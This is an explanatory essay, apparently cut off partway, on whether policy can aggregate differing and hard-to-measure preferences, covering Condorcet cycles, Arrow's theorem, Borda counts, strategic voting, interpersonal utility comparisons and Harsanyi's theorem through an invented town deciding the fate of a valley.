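# Can policy aggregate people's differing preferences, including those that resist measurement?

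## What would it mean for a policy to aggregate people's preferences?

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Elections do this, and so, more loosely, do markets, opinion surveys and the cost-benefit studies ministries write before building a road. Social choice theory, the study of such procedures, began with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting methods in eighteenth-century France. It took its modern form around 1950 in the work of the American economist Kenneth Arrow. In a Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) described the field's common subject as the relation between a group's decisions and its members' views and interests.

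In an invented example, a town owns one undeveloped valley. It can flood the valley for a reservoir (R), build housing (H), or leave it wild (W). The residents fall into three groups of equal size.

| Group | Ranking, best first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well-owners | R, H, W | Their wells failed in a drought, and they do not want to live through that fear again. |
| Parents | H, W, R | Their grown children had to leave town to find a home, and a reservoir would drown the old churchyard. |
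| Walkers | W, R, H | The valley is the last place nearby with no sign of people, and open water would at least keep the birds. |

Every option costs money, but none of these reasons is about money.

### Rankings and numbers

A preference is a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, so "the well-owners like the reservoir" does not yet state one, while "the well-owners prefer the reservoir to the housing" does. A preference ordering is a person's ranking of the options, with no information about how much more she wants one than another. In 1950 Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, required two things of such an ordering. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B in this person's eyes". Then:

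- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, in which case she is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again for B, and pays a third time to get A back, which leaves her with the same stamp and thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that some sum of money is always worth paying for the preferred stamp, which a critic can deny. Real people also violate transitivity in milder ways. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the cup before. Nobody can taste one extra grain, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

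Ordinal utility assigns higher numbers to preferred options, and the numbers convey only that ordering. For the well-owners, R = 3, H = 2, W = 1 represents the same preferences as R = 900, H = 2, W = 1. Economists switched to ordinal utility about a century ago, largely because Vilfredo Pareto pointed out that nobody could accurately measure pleasure.

Cardinal utility also represents strength of preference, through the differences between its numbers. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive these numbers from choices between gambles. Suppose a well-owner's utility is set at 1 for the reservoir and 0 for the wild valley. She is offered either the housing for certain or a gamble that yields the reservoir with probability *p* and the wild valley otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.9, her utility for housing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1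 × 0 = 0.9. Her neighbour may be indifferent only when *p* is 0.2, which would make housing barely better than the wild valley for the neighbour. Both rank the options R, H, W, so their rankings alone don't show this difference.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 on a Celsius thermometer. So we can use the numbers to compare gaps within one person's preferences, but not to show that this well-owner gains more from the reservoir than a walker loses. That would take an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more or less from an option than another.

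### From many rankings to one

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. The formal definition is very permissive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Any table that pairs each possible combination of individual rankings with a collective result counts as a rule. Majority voting qualifies, but so does dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking every time, and so does a rule that returns the same ranking whatever anyone wants. If we treat the town's three groups as three voters and exclude ties, each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 216 combinations. Each combination can be paired with any of six collective rankings, so there are 6 to the power 216 possible rules, a number with 169 digits. Nearly all of them are absurd, so theorists start with conditions that a decent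 rule should meet and look for rules that meet them.

The least controversial condition is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too. Suppose an engineer proposes a fourth option, the same reservoir behind a dam that may burst. Everyone prefers R to that, so the town should as well. But the principle does not settle the town's dispute, because for every pair among R, H and W one group disagrees with the other two. Majority votes on the pairs do not settle it either, because each option loses to one of the others. Arrow made a related complaint that economists of the time had retreated to identifying the situations in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. There are usually many of these, and a society still needs some way to choose among them.

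Even a unanimous preference can rest on mistaken beliefs. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their beliefs cannot both be true, so their agreement is a poor reason for anyone else to think the duel is a good idea.

The inputs an aggregation rule needs also depend on its purpose. Using only people's rankings of the options is easier to defend for a town clerk counting ballots than for a planner trying to work out which outcome would be best for the town. Sen argued that the planner may be justified in using more information, such as measures of welfare that allow comparisons between people, and may even need it.

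### Which preferences should count

So far "what people want" has passed as one thing. It covers at least four.

A taste is what a person likes or wants for herself. An interest is whatever makes her life go better, whether or not she wants it. A value is a standard she holds about how things ought to be. A judgement about what is good for everyone is the conclusion she reaches when she applies her values to a case and considers other people's claims. One person's tastes, interests, values and judgements can favour different options. For example, one of the parents might love the view over the valley and hate building noise, so his tastes favour W. He might also have a kidney disease that makes a failed water supply dangerous, so his interest favours R. And he might think a town owes its young people somewhere to live and conclude that it should build, so his value and his judgement favour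 H. His first choice would differ depending on whether it was identified by a survey of what he enjoys, a medical assessment or a vote.

According to Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, Sen writes "interests" and "judgements" for roughly what Arrow calls "tastes" and "values". Arrow's values are broader than the ones defined here, because they include all of a person's desires, even her sense of fairness. Arrow thought that social welfare depends on these values, but that markets respond only to tastes. A man may enjoy his neighbour's well-kept lawn, for example, but he does not pay for it, so no price reflects his enjoyment.

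Arrow doubted that there is a neutral way to exclude preferences about other people's business when deciding which preferences to count. Formally, a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land is the same kind of preference as his distaste for the religion of people on another continent. Most people would count the first and ignore the second. Arrow did not object, but he insisted that the decision is "itself a value judgment".

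In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves and as citizens to get what they think is right for the community, and that the two often conflict. He said he drove a car that leaked oil and hated the bus, yet voted for candidates who promised to tax gasoline to pay for public transport. He also described a meeting in Lewiston, New York, near a site where the federal government had buried radioactive waste. Parents there were frightened by leukemia cases among local children. A speaker on the officials' side suggested that if the residents knew the facts and chose in a free market, they would choose to live near such a site. This argument measures the value of something to a person by willingness to pay, the most money they would give up to obtain it. The residents did not see what it had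 to do with their complaint.

These confessions are good evidence that one person can hold two rankings, but weaker evidence that the citizen's ranking should win, since voting requires almost no sacrifice and a bus ride takes an hour. Gravel and colleagues discuss the harder case of Bob, a member of parliament who campaigns against illegal immigration and employs an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. They test his consistency by asking what would follow if everyone had his taste and society combined those tastes by a method he accepts. The result would be a policy Bob opposes, so he is inconsistent. But he could become consistent by either dismissing the babysitter or changing his politics, and the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A government whose citizens are divided against themselves in this way cannot use logic to decide which side to count.

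Gravel and colleagues also separate values about outcomes from values about how a group should decide. A walker may want the valley left alone and also believe that the town should do whatever most residents vote for. If most residents vote for housing, she doesn't get the outcome she wanted, but the town has decided in the way she thinks it should.

### Three ways for a preference to be qualitative

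A qualitative preference is one that is hard to express as a number. It can be hard for three different reasons, and a solution to one may not help with another.

The information about people's preferences may be only a ranking. The walkers, for example, have ranked the options W, R, H and said nothing more. Their ranking doesn't show how strongly they feel, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat them the same whether losing the valley would devastate them or mildly annoy them.

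The considerations behind a preference may also share no scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes treating preferences as the whole of what AI systems should serve, describes someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. (Some writers use the word more loosely, for things that have no common unit of measurement.) A person who faces such options may have an incomplete preference, which leaves some pairs unranked. Arrow's completeness condition then fails before aggregation begins,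 and anyone who insists on a full ranking will record an answer the person does not have.

Finally, some of what the walkers care about in the valley is tacit knowledge, which a person has but cannot fully put into words. A resident may also have no settled view until a pollster asks for one. On one psychological account, people construct their overall preferences when they are asked, and the wording and setting of the question affect the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly thought that people give their reasons weights in the course of deciding, rather than finding the weights already there. The difficulty in all these cases is one of evidence, because even if the town combines its survey answers correctly, the answers may not reflect what residents care about.

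A resident may leave a question blank for several reasons, and the blank alone doesn't show which applies. She may have a preference that she would discover with more information or an hour's thought. She may have several rankings she could reasonably settle on, but no basis yet for choosing between them. Or she may be unable to rank the options however long she reflects. Sending her a leaflet makes sense in the first case but probably wouldn't help in the last.

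### Three tests of success

People usually mean it as praise when they say a policy "aggregates preferences", but they may be praising different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a combination of the preferences people report may not match value, welfare or what is acceptable to those affected. When assessing a public policy, it helps to ask separately whether it reflects what people want, whether they accept it as legitimate, and whether it makes their lives better.

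Whether a policy reflects what people want depends on how well the result matches their preferences, which in turn depends on whether one counts their tastes or their judgements. Its legitimacy depends heavily on how the decision was made and whether those who lost think the town had the right to make it. The Lewiston speaker may have been correct about what residents would choose in a market, but the parents' anger suggests that a policy built on that prediction would still have lacked legitimacy.

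Whether lives go better depends on what makes a life good. On one view, it is material conditions such as food, shelter and health care. On another, it is getting what one wishes for, which brings this test very close to the test of what people want. But people's wishes can rest on false information, and some are malicious. Defenders of this view therefore usually appeal to the preferences a person would have if she were calm, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning, which are hard to discover. A third view identifies welfare with a state of mind such as happiness. Its defenders must explain what is wrong with an arrangement that oppresses people who have learned to be content. People also often choose out of commitment to a cause or to other people. A walker who votes to save the valley for her grandchildren's generation has expressed a preference, but it is not obvious that she is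 better off when she wins.

The same reservoir can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the council builds it without asking anyone, and a severe drought follows the next summer. Residents are better off for the water, but many of them may still say, with some justification, that the council had no right to build it. Suppose instead that all three groups rank the reservoir first because of an engineer's report, the town votes for it unanimously, and the report turns out to be wrong about the rock under the dam. The town got what it wanted by a procedure everyone accepted, but the reservoir won't hold water and the valley is lost.

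## Can people's rankings alone settle a collective choice?

People's rankings alone can settle a choice between two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when an odd number of people choose between two options, majority voting is the only rule that always produces one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes a winning option lose because it gained a supporter. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, explains why. Suppose a rule let an option with four supporters beat one with five. To treat all voters alike and both options alike, the rule would have to favour the smaller side in every four-to-five split, so the winning option would lose if one opponent switched to it.

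The valley has three options, and a count of each pair goes like this:

| Vote | In favour of the first | In favour of the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| R against H | Well-owners, walkers | Parents | R |
| H against W | Well-owners, parents | Walkers | H |
| W against R | Parents, walkers | Well-owners | W |

Two of the town's three groups prefer the reservoir to the housing, two prefer the housing to the wild valley, and two prefer the wild valley to the reservoir. This is a Condorcet cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though every resident's ranking is consistent. Whichever option the town chooses, two thirds of its residents will prefer the same alternative.

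Suppose the mayor holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the town starts with R against H, R wins and then loses to W. If it starts with H against W, H wins and then loses to R. If it starts with W against R, W wins and then loses to H. The option held back for the final vote always wins, so a mayor who knows the rankings can choose the outcome by setting the order of the votes.

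The procedure can decide the result even when there is no cycle. Grossi retells a case from the Roman Senate, where Pliny was presiding over a debate about a dead consul's freedmen. Some senators wanted to acquit them, some to banish them and some to execute them. Pliny favoured acquittal. Under the usual practice, the Senate would first have voted on guilt, and his side would have lost. It would then have chosen banishment over death. Pliny therefore demanded a single three-way vote, in which acquittal would come first with about a third of the senators behind it, although a clear majority preferred banishment.

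A cleverer way of counting still can't pick a winner for the town if it treats the three groups alike and the three options alike. Suppose we relabel the options so that R becomes H, H becomes W and W becomes R. The well-owners' ranking turns into the parents', the parents' into the walkers', and the walkers' into the well-owners'. The town still has the same three rankings, so the result must stay the same even though the options have swapped names. That is possible only if all three tie. The town could draw lots, but the rankings give no reason to choose one option over another.

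### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the valley is just an unlucky case. Arrow's theorem addresses this by considering every possible rule and every possible set of rankings at once. Write x ≽ᵢ y if person i finds x at least as good as y, and x ≻ᵢ y if she strictly prefers it. The same signs without a subscript stand for the collective ranking. A profile is a full list of everyone's rankings, and f is the aggregation rule. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, the conditions are:

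- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any rankings people might have. In symbols, f(≽₁, …, ≽ₙ) exists for every list of n complete and transitive rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, possibly with ties. In symbols, the collective ≽ is complete and transitive, as each person's ranking is.
- Weak Pareto: this is the Pareto principle in symbols. If x ≻ᵢ y for every person i, then x ≻ y.
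- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. If everyone ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, then x ≽ y in the first exactly when x ≽ y in the second.
- Nondictatorship: nobody always gets her way. There is no person j such that, in every profile and for all x and y, x ≻ⱼ y guarantees x ≻ y.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs, for example, fails social ordering because it produces a cycle for the town.

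UC San Diego's *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011) gives a short proof, taken from Sen, that the first four conditions imply a dictator. A group is decisive if, for any options x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, whatever anyone else wants. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

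The proof first shows that if a group can decide one pair of options against everyone else's wishes, it can decide every pair. Suppose the rule puts R above H whenever the well-owners want that and everyone else wants the opposite. Now let the well-owners rank R, H, W in that order, while everyone else puts H first and ranks R and W below it in either order. Then R ≻ H by assumption and H ≻ W because everyone agrees, so R ≻ W by transitivity. This holds however the other residents rank R against W. By independence, the result depends only on people's rankings of R and W, so the well-owners can put R above W whatever the others want.

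That replaced the lower option in the pair. To replace the upper one, let the well-owners rank W, R, H and everyone else put R last. Then W ≻ R by unanimity and R ≻ H by supposition, so W ≻ H, again however the others rank W and H. Repeating these two moves covers every ordered pair, so the well-owners are decisive.

Now suppose that the well-owners and parents are decisive together, and consider the town's actual rankings. Both groups rank H above W, so H ≻ W. The rule must also compare R with W, and there are two possibilities:

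- If R ≻ W, the well-owners have prevailed against everyone else, since the parents and walkers both prefer W. By independence they would prevail whenever people divided this way over R and W, and we have just seen that such power spreads to all pairs. The well-owners are therefore decisive on their own.
- If not, then W ≽ R. Together with H ≻ W, this gives H ≻ R by transitivity. Only the parents rank H above R, so by the same reasoning the parents are decisive on their own.

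The same argument applies to any decisive group with at least two members. We split the group in two, give one part the well-owners' ranking and the other the parents' ranking, and give any outsiders the walkers' ranking. One of the two parts will then be decisive. If we start with the whole population and keep splitting the decisive part, we eventually reach one decisive person, who is a dictator. The proof relies mainly on Condorcet's cycle, which is why the theorem is more than a list of faults in particular voting systems.

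### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow showed that no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting his other conditions. A given rule may still do well on the combinations that actually come up, and Arrow later remarked that he had only proved that every system can work badly at times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker read the result as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible, but that reading goes too far.

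The theorem also applies only to rules that take rankings as input. Suppose residents instead grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the town orders the options by their middle grades. With an odd number of voters, this method meets reworded versions of all five conditions. The reservoir's middle grade depends only on the grades people give the reservoir, so adding a fourth option doesn't change it. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left this possibility out. But the method depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If each resident has her own threshold for the word, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings do, and a closely related theorem applies. Adding up people's utilities also avoids the theorem's conclusion, provided one person's gain can be compared with another's.

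Anyone who wants to use only rankings has to give up one of the conditions. Few people want to give up unanimity or accept a dictator, so most would choose among the other three.

### Restricting the rankings

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a common pattern of preferences that prevents cycles. In this pattern, called single-peaked, the options can be arranged along one line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

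Suppose five councillors must decide how many homes to build, and their ideal numbers are 0, 20, 50, 80 and 300. In a vote between 50 and any larger number, the councillors who want 0, 20 and 50 will vote for 50. In a vote between 50 and any smaller number, the councillors who want 50, 80 and 300 will. So the ideal of the median voter, who has as many people on one side of her as on the other, beats every alternative. Black proved that with an odd number of single-peaked voters, majority voting always produces a proper ranking with the median voter's ideal at the top. The council would still build 50 homes if the councillor who wants 300 wanted 3,000 instead.

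The valley does not fit this pattern. When three options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle one last. But in the town every option is some group's last choice, so none can go in the middle. The residents are weighing water, homes and wildness, and no single line captures all three. When a choice has several dimensions, a majority winner generally exists only if opinions are balanced almost perfectly around a central point. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) call this condition highly unlikely in large elections.

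Some theorists hope that discussion can make preferences more single-peaked. But even knowing exactly what people want doesn't always help. Arrow observed that if selfish people are dividing a pie, the rule for combining their preferences never has to handle someone who prefers a smaller slice. Majority votes still cycle, though. Suppose Ann and Bob vote to take half each and leave Carl nothing. Bob and Carl would both do better if Bob took three quarters and Carl took one quarter. Ann can then offer Carl three quarters and keep a quarter, which both prefer. After that, Ann and Bob would both do better by going back to halves. Much of public policy consists of dividing budgets, so I don't expect single-peaked preferences to be the normal case there.

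### Giving up a full collective ranking

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was demanding from a society the kind of rationality that belongs to a person. Why should a town have a transitive ranking at all? Arrow later answered that transitivity stops the outcome from depending on the path taken to it. The mayor's choice of voting order illustrates that dependence.

A milder proposal keeps transitivity for strict preferences but drops it for ties. Sen showed that this is compatible with the other four conditions. One such rule ranks x above y only if everyone prefers x, and otherwise treats them as tied. In the town, it ties R, H and W. The philosopher Allan Gibbard then proved that all rules of this type create an oligarchy, a group that prevails whenever its members agree and in which each member can block a collective preference she opposes. Under the unanimity rule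 everybody is in the oligarchy, so everybody has a veto. Leaving disputed pairs unranked instead of tied makes little practical difference, because the council still needs a way to choose. If it does nothing while it looks for one, the valley stays wild, as the walkers want.

Some political scientists even see cycles as useful protection against a tyranny of the majority. If every majority can be beaten by another, a group that loses today may be on the winning side next year. That prospect offers less comfort when a decision is hard to reverse, such as flooding a valley, than when it can be changed later, such as setting a tax rate.

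### Giving up independence

Borda's rule uses more of each ranking than a vote on pairs does. Each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it, so with three options the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The option with the most points wins. In the town, R, H and W get three points each, so Borda's rule produces a tie, as any even-handed rule must.

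The rule breaks independence. Suppose ten councillors are choosing between the reservoir and the housing, and six prefer the reservoir, so it wins by six points to four. Then a developer adds a third option, the same housing in an uglier brick, which every councillor ranks immediately below the original housing.

| Councillors | Ranking | Points for R | Points for H | Points for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
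| Six | R, H, D | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Four | H, D, R | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | | 12 | 14 | 4 |

The housing now wins, although nobody has changed how they rank it against the reservoir. Barbaro and Kurella offer a defence of this result, using an example with the same proportions. The minority ranks another option between its favourite and the majority's, which may mean that it feels more strongly. That will sometimes be true, but here there is an option between the two only because the developer added it, and the four councillors may care no more than the six.

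Arrow defended independence by arguing that if a candidate dies after the polls close, the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead one. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied that the condition excludes much more than rankings of dead candidates. When comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush in the 2000 American presidential election, it makes sense to ignore how voters would have ranked Abraham Lincoln, but it is much less obvious that we should ignore how they ranked Ralph Nader, who was running.

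Fairness can also depend on options that nobody proposes. In an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To tell whether either envies the other, we need to know whether each would prefer to swap baskets, even if no swap is on offer. Under independence, we can't use that information when comparing the current allocation with a third one. I find this a better reason to relax independence than any argument for the Borda count, but it only supports using people's views of a swap to check for envy. A points system that rewards whoever adds a duplicate option needs a separate defence.

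### Misreporting

So far, we have assumed that voters rank the options honestly. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, when at least three options can win. Every such rule either is a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

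The well-owners are in such a situation if the mayor holds a vote between R and H first, then one between the winner and W. If everyone votes honestly, R wins the first vote and W wins the second, which is the well-owners' worst outcome. But if the well-owners vote for H over R, even though R is their first choice, H beats R with the parents' help and then beats W, so the well-owners get their second choice instead of their last.

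Borda's rule is notoriously open to strategic voting, because a voter can help her favourite by ranking its main rival last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and four candidates, in which a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. One voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter submits A, C, D, B instead, B drops to 9 points and A wins. The other two can retaliate by submitting B, C, D, A. Then B and C tie for first place with 9 points each, even though all three voters prefer both A and B to C. Borda reportedly answered critics by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the method in the fifteenth century for electing Holy Roman Emperors, wanted the voters to take oaths first.

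The theorem guarantees only that in some situation a voter could gain by lying, and exploiting that opportunity usually takes good information about how others will vote. The theorem also assumes that people may hold any ranking. If the five councillors build the median number of homes they request, none of them can gain by lying. The one who wants 300 homes changes nothing by asking for 3,000, and would lower the result by asking for fewer than 50.

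### How often do majorities cycle?

In national elections, cycles in majority preference apparently almost never prevent a majority winner. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or presidential candidates on an eleven-point scale. They converted the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. A cycle left only one election without a majority winner, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates and found cycles in five.

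This is much stronger evidence than researchers had a decade earlier, when Van Deemen (2014) concluded in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* that the matter was unsettled. It still rests on some assumptions. For instance, Barbaro and Kurella placed parties that a respondent hadn't rated at the bottom of her ranking, though using median ratings instead made no real difference. They also mention Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that strictly beat all the others, although every election had at least one that no other party beat.

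The likely explanation is that voters' rankings approximately meet Black's condition. Hardly any large electorate is perfectly single-peaked, but voters tend to dislike parties that are far from them on the left–right scale, so few rank a centrist party last. In the Netherlands in 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings of the three parties in the closest contest, and fewer than 20% ranked the centrist party, D66, last.

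That explanation is also a reason for caution about policy, because options such as a reservoir, a housing estate and a wild valley don't fall along a familiar line as parties do. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a much wider range of rankings, including sports results, and finds an option that strictly beats all others in 86% of cases. Among rankings of cities, the figure is only 37%. In another 28%, some city is unbeaten but tied with a rival. In the remaining 35%, every city loses to another, which can happen only if there is a cycle. These rankings are not votes on public policy either, but they are evidence that the near-absence of cycles among parties does not hold for rankings in general.

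Even when one party or candidate would beat every other head to head, it may not win under the voting system used. Barbaro and Kurella found that under proportional representation, such a party came first in only 61% of elections. The Dutch party D66 was such a party in 2017 and got 12% of the vote. Barbaro and Kurella also estimate that Vicente Fox, who won the most votes in Mexico's 2000 presidential election, would have lost to each of the other candidates head to head.

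## Can strength of preference be compared and added across people?

The town's rankings end in a three-way tie, so it needs more than the order of its residents' preferences. Suppose it asks them the gamble questions that yield cardinal utilities, and the members of each group give the same answers. Each person's best option is set at 1 and their worst at 0.

| Group | R | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
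| Well-owners | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Parents | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Walkers | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Housing wins because it is the parents' favourite and a tolerable second best for the well-owners. But scoring everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1 is only a convention. Suppose the gap between best and worst matters twice as much for the walkers as for anyone else. Their row becomes 0.4, 0 and 2, the sums become 1.4, 1.6 and 2.5, and the wild valley wins. A 10% increase in the walkers' scale would be enough for the wild valley to tie with housing. The town could not learn which scale to use by asking more questions about gambles.

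### What a rule is allowed to know

In 1970 Sen recast Arrow's problem as one about information. Each person now has a welfare number for every option, and the theorist has to decide which features of the numbers mean something. Ten centimetres and a hundred millimetres are the same length, and a sensible rule should treat them alike. Whether a rule can meet Arrow's conditions depends on what we count as a mere change of units:

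- If only each person's ranking means anything, we are back in Arrow's own case, and no rule meets his conditions.
- If the gaps within each person's scale also mean something, but everyone has a separate scale, Sen proved that there is still no such rule. Doubling the walkers' numbers is then a mere change of units, which should not affect the result, but it does affect the sums.
- If we can compare gaps between people, we have to rescale everybody by the same factor. That leaves the order of the sums unchanged, so adding utilities becomes possible and meets all of Arrow's conditions.
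- If we can compare levels, and say that a parent under one option is worse off than a walker under another, we can rank options by how well the worst-off person does. This rule is called maximin.

So measuring strength of preference more precisely within each person doesn't help by itself, because the town also needs some comparison between people. It can't apply maximin to the table above, for example, because scoring everyone's worst option as zero doesn't mean that they would all be equally badly off.

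### Are other minds inscrutable?

Economists in the tradition of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used to add up different people's utilities. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that comparisons between people had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", he wrote in 1938. We can learn from people's choices what a walker would give up to save the valley and what a parent would give up to have his children nearby, but not whose loss would hurt more.

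According to Sen, Robbins and others drew on logical positivism, a philosophy that treated untestable claims of this kind as meaningless. Most economists were persuaded and relied instead on the Pareto principle. Sen finds this criticism odd because the obvious complaint about adding up utilities is that the total ignores how they are distributed, yet without comparisons between people, economists could say even less about distribution. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) also blames positivism for an "unnatural" reading of Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox, which convinced many economists that the subject was a dead end.

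The economist John Harsanyi answered in 1955 that people compare minds all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. They assume that two people with similar backgrounds who behave alike also feel alike, unless there is evidence of a difference. Nobody can test this assumption directly. But we rely on much the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all, so Robbins's standard would rule out far more than welfare economics. This seems right, but the assumption is less safe when people are unalike, as they often are in policy disputes.

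Sen replied that rough comparisons can be enough. We don't need to know exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with other Romans' misery to conclude that total welfare fell when Rome burned, even if Nero enjoyed it. Sen called this partial comparability. We allow a range of sets of scales for comparing people's welfare, rather than fixing one, and rank one option above another only if its total is higher under every set in the range.

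Suppose the town agrees that no group's scale should count for more than one and a half times another's. Housing does worst against the reservoir when the parents get a weight of 1 and the other groups get 1.5. Housing still wins, by 1.9 to 1.8, so the town can drop the reservoir. It can't choose between housing and the wild valley this way, because housing wins under equal weights and the wild valley wins if the walkers alone get 1.5.

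### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi also had an argument for adding utilities that doesn't begin by comparing anyone. It concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the original theorem before extending it to people who can't rank everything. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person i has complete and transitive preferences over lotteries and ranks them by the expected value of a utility function uᵢ.
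- Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, u₀.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.

It follows that there are weights θ₁, …, θₙ and a constant γ such that

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

The constant doesn't affect the ranking. If society must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, we can choose weights that are all zero or positive.

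The proof starts from the third assumption, which implies that two lotteries have the same social utility if they give each person the same expected utility. Social utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides which of two lotteries to hold, each person's expected utility is the average of what she would get from the two, and the first two assumptions require social utility to be the average of its two values as well. The same holds for a biased coin, with the averages weighted by its probabilities. Social utility must therefore be a weighted sum of individual expected utilities plus a constant, because no other function averages this way for every possible mixture.

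Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption. Suppose two equally needy families apply for the last vacant house. If they have equal weights, the weighted sum is the same whether one of them is simply given the house or a coin toss decides. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. This objection, which the economist Peter Diamond made in 1967, suggests that a society may reasonably care about how chances are distributed as well as about outcomes. The theorem also requires everyone to accept the same probabilities. Danan and colleagues note that it becomes an impossibility result when people's beliefs about what is likely differ. This is a serious restriction in the valley, where residents may disagree about the chance of another drought.

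Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not determine the weights. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 lead to housing, while weights of 1, 1 and 2 lead to the wild valley. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 also satisfy the conditions as stated, and they make the well-owners dictators. We could rule out zero weights by requiring that society prefer an option that benefits someone and harms nobody, but the positive weights could still be unequal, and "equal" has no meaning until we have settled how to compare the scales.

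Sen raised a further objection, which the economist John Weymark developed in 1991. Utilities derived from gambles represent a person's choices between gambles, and the theorem does not show that they also measure her welfare. Perhaps the well-owners' utility of 0.6 for housing is so high because they hate taking risks. They would accept the houses to avoid a gamble that might leave them without water, but the houses would give them only 0.36 of the benefit of the reservoir. If the other groups' numbers do measure welfare on the same scale, total welfare is 1.2 for the reservoir, 1.36 for housing and 1.5 for the wild valley. The wild valley then produces the most welfare, even though housing has the highest sum of gamble utilities. On this view, Harsanyi proved that a certain kind of society can represent its preferences as a weighted sum of utilities, but not that it should maximize total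 welfare.

The philosopher John Broome has defended Harsanyi by arguing that we have no precise idea of "how much better" apart from how we weigh goods against each other, including under risk. If he is right, that is a reason to adopt gamble utilities as the measure of welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem itself does not show that they measure it.

### Making people pay for votes

Quadratic voting charges people for their influence, which is meant to avoid the need to observe their preferences directly. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) begins with a town voting on a park. The park is worth $100 to each of 10,000 people, and 11,000 others would each pay $2 to avoid it. The majority blocks the park, although the gains would exceed the losses by $978,000.

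Selling votes at a flat $1 each would not fix this. Suppose each extra vote raises the buyer's chance of winning by one percentage point. A woman who stands to gain $1,000 from a project values a vote at $10, so she buys many. A man who stands to lose $50 values a vote at 50 cents, so he buys none. She would win even against thirty such men, whose combined loss of $1,500 exceeds her gain.

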